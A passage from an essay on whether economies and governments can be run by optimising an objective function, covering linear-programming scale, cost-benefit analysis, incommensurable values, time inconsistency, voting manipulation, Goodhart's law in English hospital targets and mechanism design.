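where n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error one will accept. If m grows in line with n, the effort grows like n to the power 3.5. A thousand times as many variables then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. But a plan must also account for location, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. If the same product in each of a thousand places counts as a different good, there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Shalizi thought computers would have to improve for about half a century to bring that back down to one second.

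Fourteen years later, a solver has handled a problem of this size in about half an hour. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread the work over graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for training AI. Some of their results show that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Problem | Variables | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
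| Artificial problem of sending many goods through a network | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 32 minutes on 76 GPUs |
| Training a classifier on public data | 259 million | 150 million | 10.4 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Heat-source benchmark, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Heat-source benchmark, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | Not solved |

Shalizi's formula is a worst-case guarantee for a different kind of solver. The new solver repeatedly multiplies the table of coefficients by lists of numbers, and the time for each round depends mainly on how many coefficients are not zero. In the largest problem, each variable appears in only about three constraints. Shalizi had considered whether an economy might have a structure that makes planning easier, but looked mainly for parts that could be solved separately, and rightly objected that everything in an economy is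 connected. However, a connected problem can still have few direct links, as a road network does.

The largest problem is still easier than a national plan. A plan covering 12 million products in a thousand places would need about 12 billion constraints just to balance supply and use, some 6,000 times as many as the artificial problem had. Real production processes also use more than three inputs. Nobody has computed a plan of that size with real data, but the thousand-year estimate is no longer a good reason to think it impossible.

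There was also a theoretical advance on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. It is one of several results that the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, earlier algorithms were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size, but that size included the number of digits in the data. Recording steel in grams instead of tonnes therefore raised the limit on the number of arithmetic operations. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, that limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

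This settles one of the two biggest open questions in optimisation, but it does little to help a planner. Economic data are seldom accurate to more than a few digits, so long numbers were never the main difficulty, and a calculation with this kind of guarantee can still be very long. Dantzig's simplex method had no such guarantee but was already fast in practice. Huiberts says of it in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that "nobody's seen it not be fast".

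Both advances concern linear problems, in which the thousandth stove takes as much labour and steel as the first. But many real activities have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty, and half a flight is useless. There are more than 10¹⁵ ways to choose which of 50 possible factories to build. Good software can often avoid checking them all, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind. Koopmans adds that such economies of scale also undermine competition, so they weaken the claim that markets find the optimum as well as the case for planning.

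### Twelve billion weights

Even with a faster computer, planners need an objective to maximise. A private firm can use profit, but Shalizi points out that profit can't guide the planners of a whole economy, because they set the prices. They would need to choose a weight for every product in every place. A dictator choosing one weight a second, day and night, would take 139 days to set 12 million weights and about 380 years to set 12 billion. A committee would have to reconcile its members' priorities, with all the difficulties of forming a social ranking.

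Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan instead. Suppose they vote for 60 household goods. With the labour and steel in the example, officials could meet that target with 40 beds and 20 stoves, 15 beds and 45 stoves, or anything in between. People in cold villages and people in crowded flats would care a great deal about which mix the officials chose. Shalizi argues that filling in such details depends on values just as much as the vote did, so the officials' task is not purely technical.

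Every government delegates details, such as which beds a hospital buys. A complete plan also has officials choose between a bed and a stove on behalf of households, which mostly make that choice themselves in a market economy. But a market gives more weight to people with more money. Shalizi, who favours a form of socialism that keeps markets, regards this as a choice of values too, and an ugly one. The optimal planners made the same complaint about capitalism.

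Even a plan that everyone agreed on would disappoint people, because they often find out what they want only when they get it. Planners therefore need continuous feedback, and Shalizi knows of no proposed substitute for markets that provides it as well as they do.

### Replies from the defenders of planning

The best-known modern defence comes from Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who argue that computers can plan in physical units, using hours of labour for accounting. Their proposal removes most of the 12 billion weights by letting people buy goods in shops with credits earned by working. If a product sells for more credits than the hours of labour it took to make, planners produce more of it. However, this brings back something close to a consumer market, and officials or voters would still have to choose how much to invest and how much to spend on public services.

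Pałka argues against Hayek that whether planners can obtain the data depends on a society's technology. Firms already record what people buy, search for and watch, so planners might soon know enough to do better than a market. This argument is persuasive for stocks, deliveries and habits, which sensors and sales records capture well, but less so for how people would respond to a product they have never seen, or what a manager could achieve but prefers to hide. Pałka also worries that if planning succeeded, people might gradually give up economic freedom for convenience. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is also sympathetic to planning, accepts that the objection from knowledge is "still very valid", because a planner would not know what to compute.

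Simulations have so far done little to settle whether planning outperforms markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economy of 150 sectors. In the first ten versions of that economy, the planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. But the planner could use the full table of which industries supply which, and the firms could not. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm, and by assumption the planner never violated anyone's rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not establish that planning is better.

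Chile tried a more modest use of computers under President Salvador Allende. Project Cybersyn, designed with the British management theorist Stafford Beer between 1971 and 1973, collected figures by telex from state-run factories, which a program checked for unusual changes. Factory managers had the first chance to deal with a problem, and it went to a higher level only if they failed. Fernández Salguero, drawing on Eden Medina's history of the project, describes it as a feedback system that left decisions to people and did not try to compute an optimum for the nation. It therefore needed no national objective function and far less information than Kantorovich's method. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete, so it offers little evidence about how well such a system would run an economy.

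In *Planned Economies* (2021), Shalizi distinguishes planning a whole economy from planning within one, which every rich country does when it builds roads, dams, power grids and schools. These projects involve far fewer variables, and planners can take most prices from the surrounding market. Planners still have to decide what value to put on a shorter journey or a valley flooded by a dam.

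## Cost-benefit analysis and values without a common scale

A government considering flooding a valley for a dam usually puts a money value on everything the dam would bring or destroy, then subtracts the costs from the benefits. Governments today most often optimise this way, with net benefit as the objective function, rather than by planning the whole economy.

Analysts try to value a benefit at the most that the people affected would pay for it, which economists call willingness to pay. For things that nobody sells, such as a lower risk of death, they infer this value from related choices. Econlib's *End the Lockdowns Now* explains the usual calculation. Suppose workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to take on an added 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million, and on average the added risk kills one of them. That $10 million is the value of a statistical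 life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to be killed, and Econlib warns that it no longer applies to a policy that affects a million lives.

A US rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants makes a simple example. According to a report that the risk analyst Tammy Tengs wrote for NCPA, a think tank, the rule costs $2.8 million a year and saves at most one life a decade. In millions of dollars a year, the net benefit is at most

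0.1 × 10 − 2.8 = −1.8

The rule therefore fails the cost-benefit test unless its other benefits, such as fewer non-fatal illnesses, are worth at least $1.8 million a year. Valuing each life at $10 million favours the rule, because the report cites estimates of $3 million to $7 million.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Suppose another rule is worth $5 million to the people who live near a factory and costs the factory's owners $3 million. The neighbours could pay the owners $4 million, and both groups would be better off. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and if they don't, the owners lose $3 million.

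Economists hoped that this test would let them recommend policies without comparing one person's welfare with another's. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that it can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose Ana and Ben live off a field that can grow mostly wheat or mostly vines:

| Use of the field | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wheat | 2 loaves | 1 bottle of wine |
| Mostly vines | 1 loaf | 2 bottles of wine |

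Ana and Ben would each rather have one loaf and one bottle than two of either. If they switch from wheat to vines, Ana goes from two loaves to one and Ben goes from one bottle to two, so Ben gains and Ana loses. Ben could give Ana his extra bottle. He would then have one bottle, as before, and she would have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to the two loaves she started with. If he kept back a small glass, both would gain, so the switch passes the test.

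Now suppose they have switched, Ben has kept both bottles, and they consider going back to wheat. Ana would gain a loaf and could give it to Ben. He would then have a loaf and a bottle, which he prefers to two bottles, and she would be no worse off, so switching back also passes the test.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and reversing it would fail the test, which leaves the two uses of the field unranked. Contradictory results like this are unlikely for a minor regulation, because they require a change large enough to alter how much people value one good against another.

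A more common problem is that willingness to pay depends on income. If much poorer workers would take the same 1-in-10,000 risk for $100, the calculation values a statistical life among them at only $1 million. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for valuing lives by willingness to pay in its 2023 estimate of the harm from carbon emissions. The agency appealed to the Kaldor-Hicks test to avoid comparing people's wellbeing. Broome replies that the test lost its credibility 70 years ago and that such comparisons are unavoidable. Adding up dollars already compares people's wellbeing, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everybody.

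An analyst can correct for this with distributional weights, which fall as income rises. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, $100 for someone who earns $20,000 counts as much as $300 for someone who earns $60,000.

### What the same money could buy

The best practical argument for cost-benefit analysis is that governments make these trade-offs whether or not they state them. A government that pays for one safety measure and turns down another has put a limit on what it will spend to save a life. If nobody writes these limits down, they can differ widely from one decision to the next.

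*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compiled cost-effectiveness estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
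| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Tengs and John Graham then asked what the same money could achieve. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spent on the most cost-effective measures, the same sum would save 1,230,000 years, or 638,000 more. (The NCPA report also prints the gain as 636,000.) The method is to rank the measures by cost per year of life saved and fund them in that order, starting with the lowest, until the money runs out. In a smaller exercise with ten measures and $210 million, this saves 9,325 years of life, compared with 7,645 under existing policy and 8,999 if the measures that affect the most people are funded first.

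Their best-known figure is the 60,200 additional lives a year that the reallocation would save. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives as now for $31.1 billion less. This saving can exceed the whole $21.4 billion because some measures, such as advising pregnant smokers to quit, save several times what they cost.

Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and in 2001 took charge of the White House office that reviews regulations. The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, re-examined the underlying data and found serious problems. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and the EPA had never put 79 of these into effect. Yet Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as not implemented at all. The study therefore counted at least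 59 controls that no agency had imposed as partly or fully in force, and may have "moved" money that nobody was spending. Some measures also appear more than once with different cost estimates, including controls at phosphorus plants, which appear five times.

Tengs answered these criticisms in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs's defence was that experts believed some firms had adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and never obtained a list of the rates the study had assumed.

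They also disagreed about whether to discount future years of life, as the studies did at 5% a year. At that rate, if a measure saves a 35-year-old who lives another 42 years, the last of those years counts as about an eighth of a year, and all 42 count as about 17. Discounting favours measures that work quickly over those that prevent cancer decades later. Tengs argued that without it, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replied that pollution control can't be postponed like this, and that the cost of saving a life may rise in the meantime.

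At least one figure in the NCPA report can't be right. It estimates that seat belts on 3% of school buses cost $1.6 million a year and save one child's life a year, but it gives a cost of $2.8 million per year of life. Even discounted at 5%, a child's life amounts to about 19 years, which would make the cost about $80,000 per year of life.

The estimate of 60,200 lives therefore deserves little confidence. It is also poor evidence against environmental regulation, since more than half of the possible gain came from medicine and less than 2% from reallocating money within the EPA. But these errors are too small to explain the whole spread in costs. In Tengs's most striking example, moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus rule to sickle cell screening would pay to test the fifth of black newborns who were not being screened, and add 192 years of life.

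But someone would have to redirect the money. Phosphorus companies pay for their own emission controls, so repealing the rule would save them $2.8 million but would not fund any blood tests. Ranking every measure on one list makes most sense for a body that controls the whole budget, such as a national health service.

### Options that nobody can rank

Even such a body would have to decide how much a year of life is worth compared with other things, and some philosophers doubt that a common scale for this exists. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both. If money can't measure the value of a human life, cost-benefit analysis isn't an accurate way to weigh lives against the cost of safety equipment. It might still be good enough, since Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted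 that it could serve for practical purposes.

Options can have an ordinal ranking without a common unit of value, but the small-improvement argument aims to show that sometimes even the ranking is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Joseph Raz's version, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
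2. A slightly improved legal career, say with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.

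Neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good, so a ranking that includes both has a gap. The same reasoning applies to the dam. Someone who can't decide between cheap electricity and preserving the valley would probably still be undecided if the dam produced an extra $10,000 worth of electricity a year, so the two are not tied, because the extra electricity would have broken a tie.

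Some philosophers reply that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Others, including Broome, think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer. Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo seem to be on a par in creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors from that one to Michelangelo, each only slightly more creative than the last. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in the series could make a comparison with Mozart impossible.

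Which of these replies is correct matters a great deal to a theory of rational choice but less to a planner. If the careers have an exact ranking that nobody knows, a planner can't write it into a formula, and if the comparison is vague or the careers are on a par, there is no exact rate to find.

### What is left without an exchange rate

Suppose a town has six flood-defence schemes that cost the same, and each would clear part of a 100-hectare wood:

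| Scheme | Deaths prevented over 50 years | Woodland lost (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 80 |
| E | 10 | 100 |
| F | 6 | 50 |

The town can reject F without putting a price on anything, because C prevents more deaths and saves more woodland. The other five options form the Pareto frontier, which means that moving from one to another always improves one outcome and worsens the other. The town can identify these five by calculation, but it can't calculate which to choose unless someone specifies how many hectares of woodland are worth one life.

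The town can still choose sensibly. Sen distinguishes "optimisation", which requires an option at least as good as every other, from "maximisation", which requires only that no other option is better. Someone who can't rank the five schemes could justify any of them as maximisation, and the decision would then rest on judgement or on who has the authority to make it.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that the choice implies a rate anyway, so the town might as well state it. If the town picks C over B, it gives up 30 hectares to prevent three deaths. If it also picks C over E, it refuses to give up another 60 hectares to prevent three more. So it values preventing a death at between 10 and 20 hectares.

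This gives a range instead of a rate, and the town only knows the range once it has chosen, so the range can't have guided the choice. Some reasonable choices also don't fit any constant rate. To prefer D to C, the town must be willing to lose 40 hectares to prevent one death, but to prefer D to E, it must refuse to lose 20 hectares to prevent two. Choosing D could still be reasonable, because E would destroy the whole wood. A formula could allow for this by giving more value to the last few hectares but, as with the Dutch tax plans, finding a formula that fits is no evidence that the town was using one.

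The reply is much stronger when it concerns many decisions. Suppose one department clears 15 hectares of woodland to prevent a death, while another refuses to clear 3 to prevent another. If the second department cleared its 3 hectares and the first kept its 15, the same number of people would die and 12 more hectares would survive. Inconsistent rates can therefore leave a government worse off by everyone's standards. That is a good reason to compare departments' choices and ask for explanations, but it doesn't determine which rate they should share. The difference may also be justified, for example if one wood is ancient and the other is a plantation.

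A similar problem can arise over time. Someone free to choose between unranked options could give up the musical career for a legal one, then give that up for a musical career worse than the first. Each step looks permissible, but the person ends up worse off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Broome thinks people can avoid this by standing by their earlier choice unless they are prepared to disown it. A council can do the same by treating its past decisions as precedents.

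### Budgeting by objective

The United States once tried to organise its whole federal budget around stated objectives. Robert McNamara introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system, or PPBS, at the Defense Department in 1961. It grouped spending by purpose, so that the Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's bombers were treated as rival ways of deterring a nuclear attack. It also gave the civilian secretary more control over the armed services.

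In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt what he called a "revolutionary" system. Departments had to define their major objectives, analyse different ways of reaching them and plan their spending several years ahead (Held, 1966, *PPBS comes to Washington*). The budget office dropped the requirement in 1971, although the Defense Department kept its own version of the system.

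In a 1978 article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that program budgeting is beyond human capacity because it requires "relating causes to consequences in all important areas of policy". Since mistakes are inevitable, he thought a budget should make them easy to correct. A traditional budget has lines for staff, maintenance and supplies, and a legislature can trim any of them without reopening the question of what an agency is for. When a budget funds objectives instead, the legislature can't abandon an objective without also abandoning the organisation that depends on its funding.

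Wildavsky (1967), *PPBS*, had also seen a problem with the analyst's role. He called meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost "pure efficiency". In practice, whether an objective is worth pursuing depends on its cost, so analysts end up changing the objective to suit the money available. Wildavsky called this "mixed efficiency", and it involves making political decisions. Even sorting the budget by purpose can involve such decisions. School meals feed children, help pupils concentrate, support poor families and create demand for farm produce, and the purpose an official picks determines which other programmes the meals compete with.

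The record was more mixed than this suggests. Havens saw both successes and failures during ten years in the federal budget office, and he noted in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) that some people blamed ineptitude for the system's end. But Wildavsky's argument helps explain why cost-benefit analysis of single regulations has lasted longer. An analyst of the phosphorus rule has to forecast the effects of only one policy, while PPBS required forecasts for all of them at once.

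### US guidance in 2026

Cost-benefit analysis of individual regulations has survived, but with interruptions. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) recounts that agencies had weighed the benefits of regulation for 36 years when Donald Trump's first administration told them to eliminate two regulations for every new one, regardless of the benefits. Joe Biden repealed that order on his first day in office. In 2025, Trump's second administration revived the policy with a ratio of ten to one.

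The main guidance on method is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a revision in November 2023 set a default discount rate of 2% and kept recommendations for using distributional weights. The discount rate greatly affects the value of long-lived projects. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years counts as about $372,000 today at 2%, but only about $34,000 at 7%, the higher of the two rates in the previous version from 2003.

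The weights were controversial. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use them to overcome a bias against people on low incomes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) points to the modelling and data problems agencies would face.

The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version (Cordes 2026). That version calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses, and leaves the dollars in the total unweighted. Graham and Noe (2026) discuss what kind of distributional analysis should accompany the total.

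In November 2026, when White House review still required cost-benefit analysis, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant called for an exemption for rules on taxes and benefit payments. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes an article in which they argue that the required analysis gives no useful guidance on many rules. If a tax rule moves $100 from one household to another, for instance, its unweighted net benefit is zero before administrative costs, whichever household is poorer.

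## People who respond to the policy and to the rule

A cost-benefit analysis of a levee usually treats the houses behind it as fixed, but people decide where to build partly by guessing whether the government will protect them. An engineer can ignore the government's intentions because they don't change how water presses on the levee, whereas a policy-maker has to predict the behaviour of people who are themselves trying to predict the policy.

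### Levees and houses

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that optimal control theory is the wrong tool for planning an economy. A planner using the theory picks the best action at each moment, given the current situation and assuming that later choices will be made the same way. This works when today's results depend only on past and present decisions. In an economy, they also depend on what people expect the government to do next. Planning is therefore "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational economic agents".

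Their example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Suppose that a group of houses would be worth 5 million more to their owners on the plain than elsewhere, that a levee costs taxpayers 8 million, and that floods would do 10 million of damage without one. The net benefit to society, in millions, is then:

| | Government builds a levee | Government builds no levee |
|---|---|---|
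| Houses on the plain | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| No houses on the plain | −8 | 0 |

Once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to build the levee, since losing 3 million is better than losing 5 million. The owners can work this out in advance, so they build the houses and society loses 3 million, even though nobody makes a bad forecast or disagrees about the objective. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, the owners would stay away and society would lose nothing.

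In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's algebra, let p be the later policy, x people's earlier decision and S(x, p) the social objective. A government that decides when the time comes treats x as fixed and chooses p so that

∂S/∂p = 0

If it could commit itself beforehand, it would also count the effect of the expected policy on people's decision:

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0

The two conditions agree only if people's decision doesn't depend on the policy they expect or doesn't affect the objective. When they differ, the best plan is time-inconsistent, meaning a government that adopted it would later have a good reason to abandon it. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even if all households are identical, so it doesn't require a conflict of interest.

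### Inflation without a surprise

The best-known application is to inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, calculated that each percentage point was worth about $10 billion to the US government in 1981. In its simplest form, their model gives the policy-maker this loss to minimise:

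L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and b is the gain from each point of surprise. A policy-maker who takes πᵉ as given finds the minimum where π − b = 0, so inflation is b. But people understand this and expect b, so there is no surprise and no gain. What remains is the cost of inflation, b²/2. A binding rule of zero inflation gives a loss of zero. If b is 4, the results are:

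| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice each period | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Breaking a rule that people trusted | 0% | 4% | −8 |

The last row shows that once people expect zero inflation, the policy-maker does better on its own objective by breaking the rule than by keeping it, so the rule has to be binding.

Barro and Gordon asked whether concern for reputation could replace a binding rule. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect inflation of b for one period and then trust the policy-maker again. Breaking a zero-inflation rule gains b²/2 now and costs b²/2 next period. The later cost counts for less, so the policy-maker breaks the rule. A less ambitious promise can survive. If a loss next period counts q times as much as one today, the lowest inflation rate that the policy-maker will stick to is

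b(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With b = 4, this is about 0.2% if q is 0.9 and 1.3% if q is 0.5. Longer periods of distrust would support lower rates.

### Choosing rules instead of actions

Kydland and Prescott's argument refutes the method of choosing the best action in each period while taking expectations as given. It doesn't refute the use of an objective function, because the binding rule is better only in the sense that it scores higher on the same objective. An optimiser can therefore keep the objective but choose between whole rules instead of individual actions, predicting how people would behave under each rule.

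Patent law already works this way. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone make it, but a government known to do that would get few new drugs. Legislators instead choose how long patents should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the harm done by monopoly. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can also prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it sets them out in advance.

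Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to use economic theory to compare rules and to adopt one with "good operating characteristics". They preferred simple rules, so that anyone could see when a government broke one, and suggested a possible two-year delay before changes to tax and monetary rules took effect. Comparing rules this way depends heavily on the model, which must predict how people would behave under rules that nobody has tried.

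They simulated what happens without such a model. In their simulation, economists estimate how firms invest, and the government uses the estimate to compute the best tax credit for investment. Firms then change their behaviour, the economists re-estimate, and the government computes again. In one run, the first two rounds helped, but the policy eventually left the economy roughly 10% further from its targets than a constant credit would have. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. These results are for numbers they chose, and the process settled down in most runs, but in each of those they found a simple rule that did better.

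The inflation model suggests another remedy. If b were zero, the policy-maker would have no reason to create surprise inflation. A government that values lower unemployment may therefore do better, by its own standards, if it hands monetary policy to someone who cares only about inflation. This is one argument for giving central banks a narrow mandate. It also means that the objective society should give its officials can differ from the one it wants to maximise.

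### Ballots that depend on how they will be counted

People respond to voting rules too. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, covers rules that pick one winner from every possible set of ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite of the options that can win. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, notes that Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a whole social ranking, whereas this one covers rules that only have to pick a winner.

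Suppose three voters rank four options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. Under Borda's method, with three points for first place and none for last, A wins by 13 points to 12. One of B's two supporters can change that by falsely ranking A last:

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 | A |
| One of B's supporters reports B, C, D, A | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
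| All five voters put their favourite's main rival last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |

In the last row C wins, although every voter prefers both A and B to C. The count correctly finds the option with the most points, but the points no longer measure what the voters want. When an objective function is built from ballots, how people vote depends partly on how their votes will be counted, so changing the formula can change the ballots as well as the winner.

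The theorem shows that some set of preferences gives a voter an opportunity to gain by misreporting, not that such opportunities are common. To use one, a voter also has to know roughly how the others will vote, which is easier on a committee of five than in a national election. Some methods avoid the problem. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, though it can elect someone almost everybody dislikes.

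Majority voting also resists manipulation if preferences follow a suitable pattern. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara want library budgets of 1, 2 and 3 million, and the town adopts the median of their reports. Cara cannot raise the median by asking for 10 million, and asking for less can only lower it. Dasgupta and Maskin show that if any voting rule can resist manipulation and meet five other conditions, including the Pareto condition and equal treatment of voters, it is majority rule. But when residents are dividing money, their preferences follow no such pattern.

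### Waiting times in English hospitals

A government that judges services by statistics faces a similar difficulty. After Britain tried to control inflation through money-supply targets, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it", which is now known as Goodhart's law. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) illustrates the law with the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical test applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, but if he had known the test's threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

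Their main subject is the English health service. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each hospital and ambulance organisation a published star rating, based on about 50 kinds of targets, of which a few mattered most. Managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror", and the reported results were impressive:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
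|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Life-threatening calls reached within eight minutes by the slowest ambulance services | about 40% (1999–2000) | nearly 70% (2002–03) |

By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of those on the waiting list had been waiting that long.

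Some of this improvement was not real. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of entering, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

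Patient surveys suggest that there was also a real gain. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, although the official figure for the later year was 96%. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the approach worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more cautious because nobody systematically audited the data, so nobody knows how far losses elsewhere offset the gains. Even if Timmins is right, a government that looked only at waiting times would have counted the eye hospital as a success.

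Adding more targets helps less than one might hope. Bevan and Hood cite a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which, if there are only a few good measures, people neglect whatever the targets omit, and if there are many poor ones, people exploit the errors. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about what will be checked, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. Uncertainty helps because a formula is easier to game the more precisely people know it. But it conflicts with an argument for governing by formula, which is that a published formula lets everyone check the arithmetic.

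### Honesty as a constraint

Economists can respond by building strategic behaviour into the optimisation problem. Maskin (2009), in *Mechanism Design*, describes how economists start with a social goal and look for rules under which people pursuing their own interests will achieve it. For a national election, the rules are the voting procedure, and the designers are usually the people who wrote the constitution.

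Leonid Hurwicz introduced the central idea, incentive compatibility, in 1972. The designer still maximises an objective, but must satisfy an extra constraint:

value to each person of reporting honestly ≥ value to that person of any other report

Requiring a procedure to make honesty worthwhile is less restrictive than it looks because of a result called the revelation principle, which greatly simplifies the analysis, according to the Nobel Prize (2007) summary. Suppose a procedure leads to a certain result when everyone acts strategically. The designer could replace it with a program that asks people for their preferences and then carries out their strategies for them. Nobody would gain by lying to the program, so whatever a designer can achieve with a complicated procedure, they can also achieve with one that makes honesty worthwhile.

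For example, suppose the scores in the town's table of projects are the amounts, in thousands of euros, that each resident would pay to have the project. The town builds the project with the highest total, the clinic, and charges each resident for the loss that their report imposes on the other two:

| Resident | Best total for the other two | Their total with the clinic | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
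| Ana | 14 (road) | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 15 (library) | 8 | 7 |
| Cara | 18 (clinic) | 18 | 0 |

Ana gets a clinic worth 8 to her and is charged 4. If she exaggerated, she could get the library, which is worth 9 to her, but her charge would rise to 7 and she would be worse off. This charging rule is one of the Groves mechanisms that economists have proposed for planners. It avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by assuming that everyone values money in the same simple way, which rules out some possible preferences.

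Getting honest answers this way is expensive. The town collects 11,000 euros, and returning each person's charge would restore the incentive to lie. If the money goes elsewhere, the residents are left with a total benefit of 7,000 euros, less than the 16,000 they would have had if the town had built the library without asking anyone. The mechanism also counts what people are willing to pay, which favours the rich. It fails if residents cooperate. If Ana and Cara both claim that the library is worth 100,000 euros to them, the town builds it and charges nobody.

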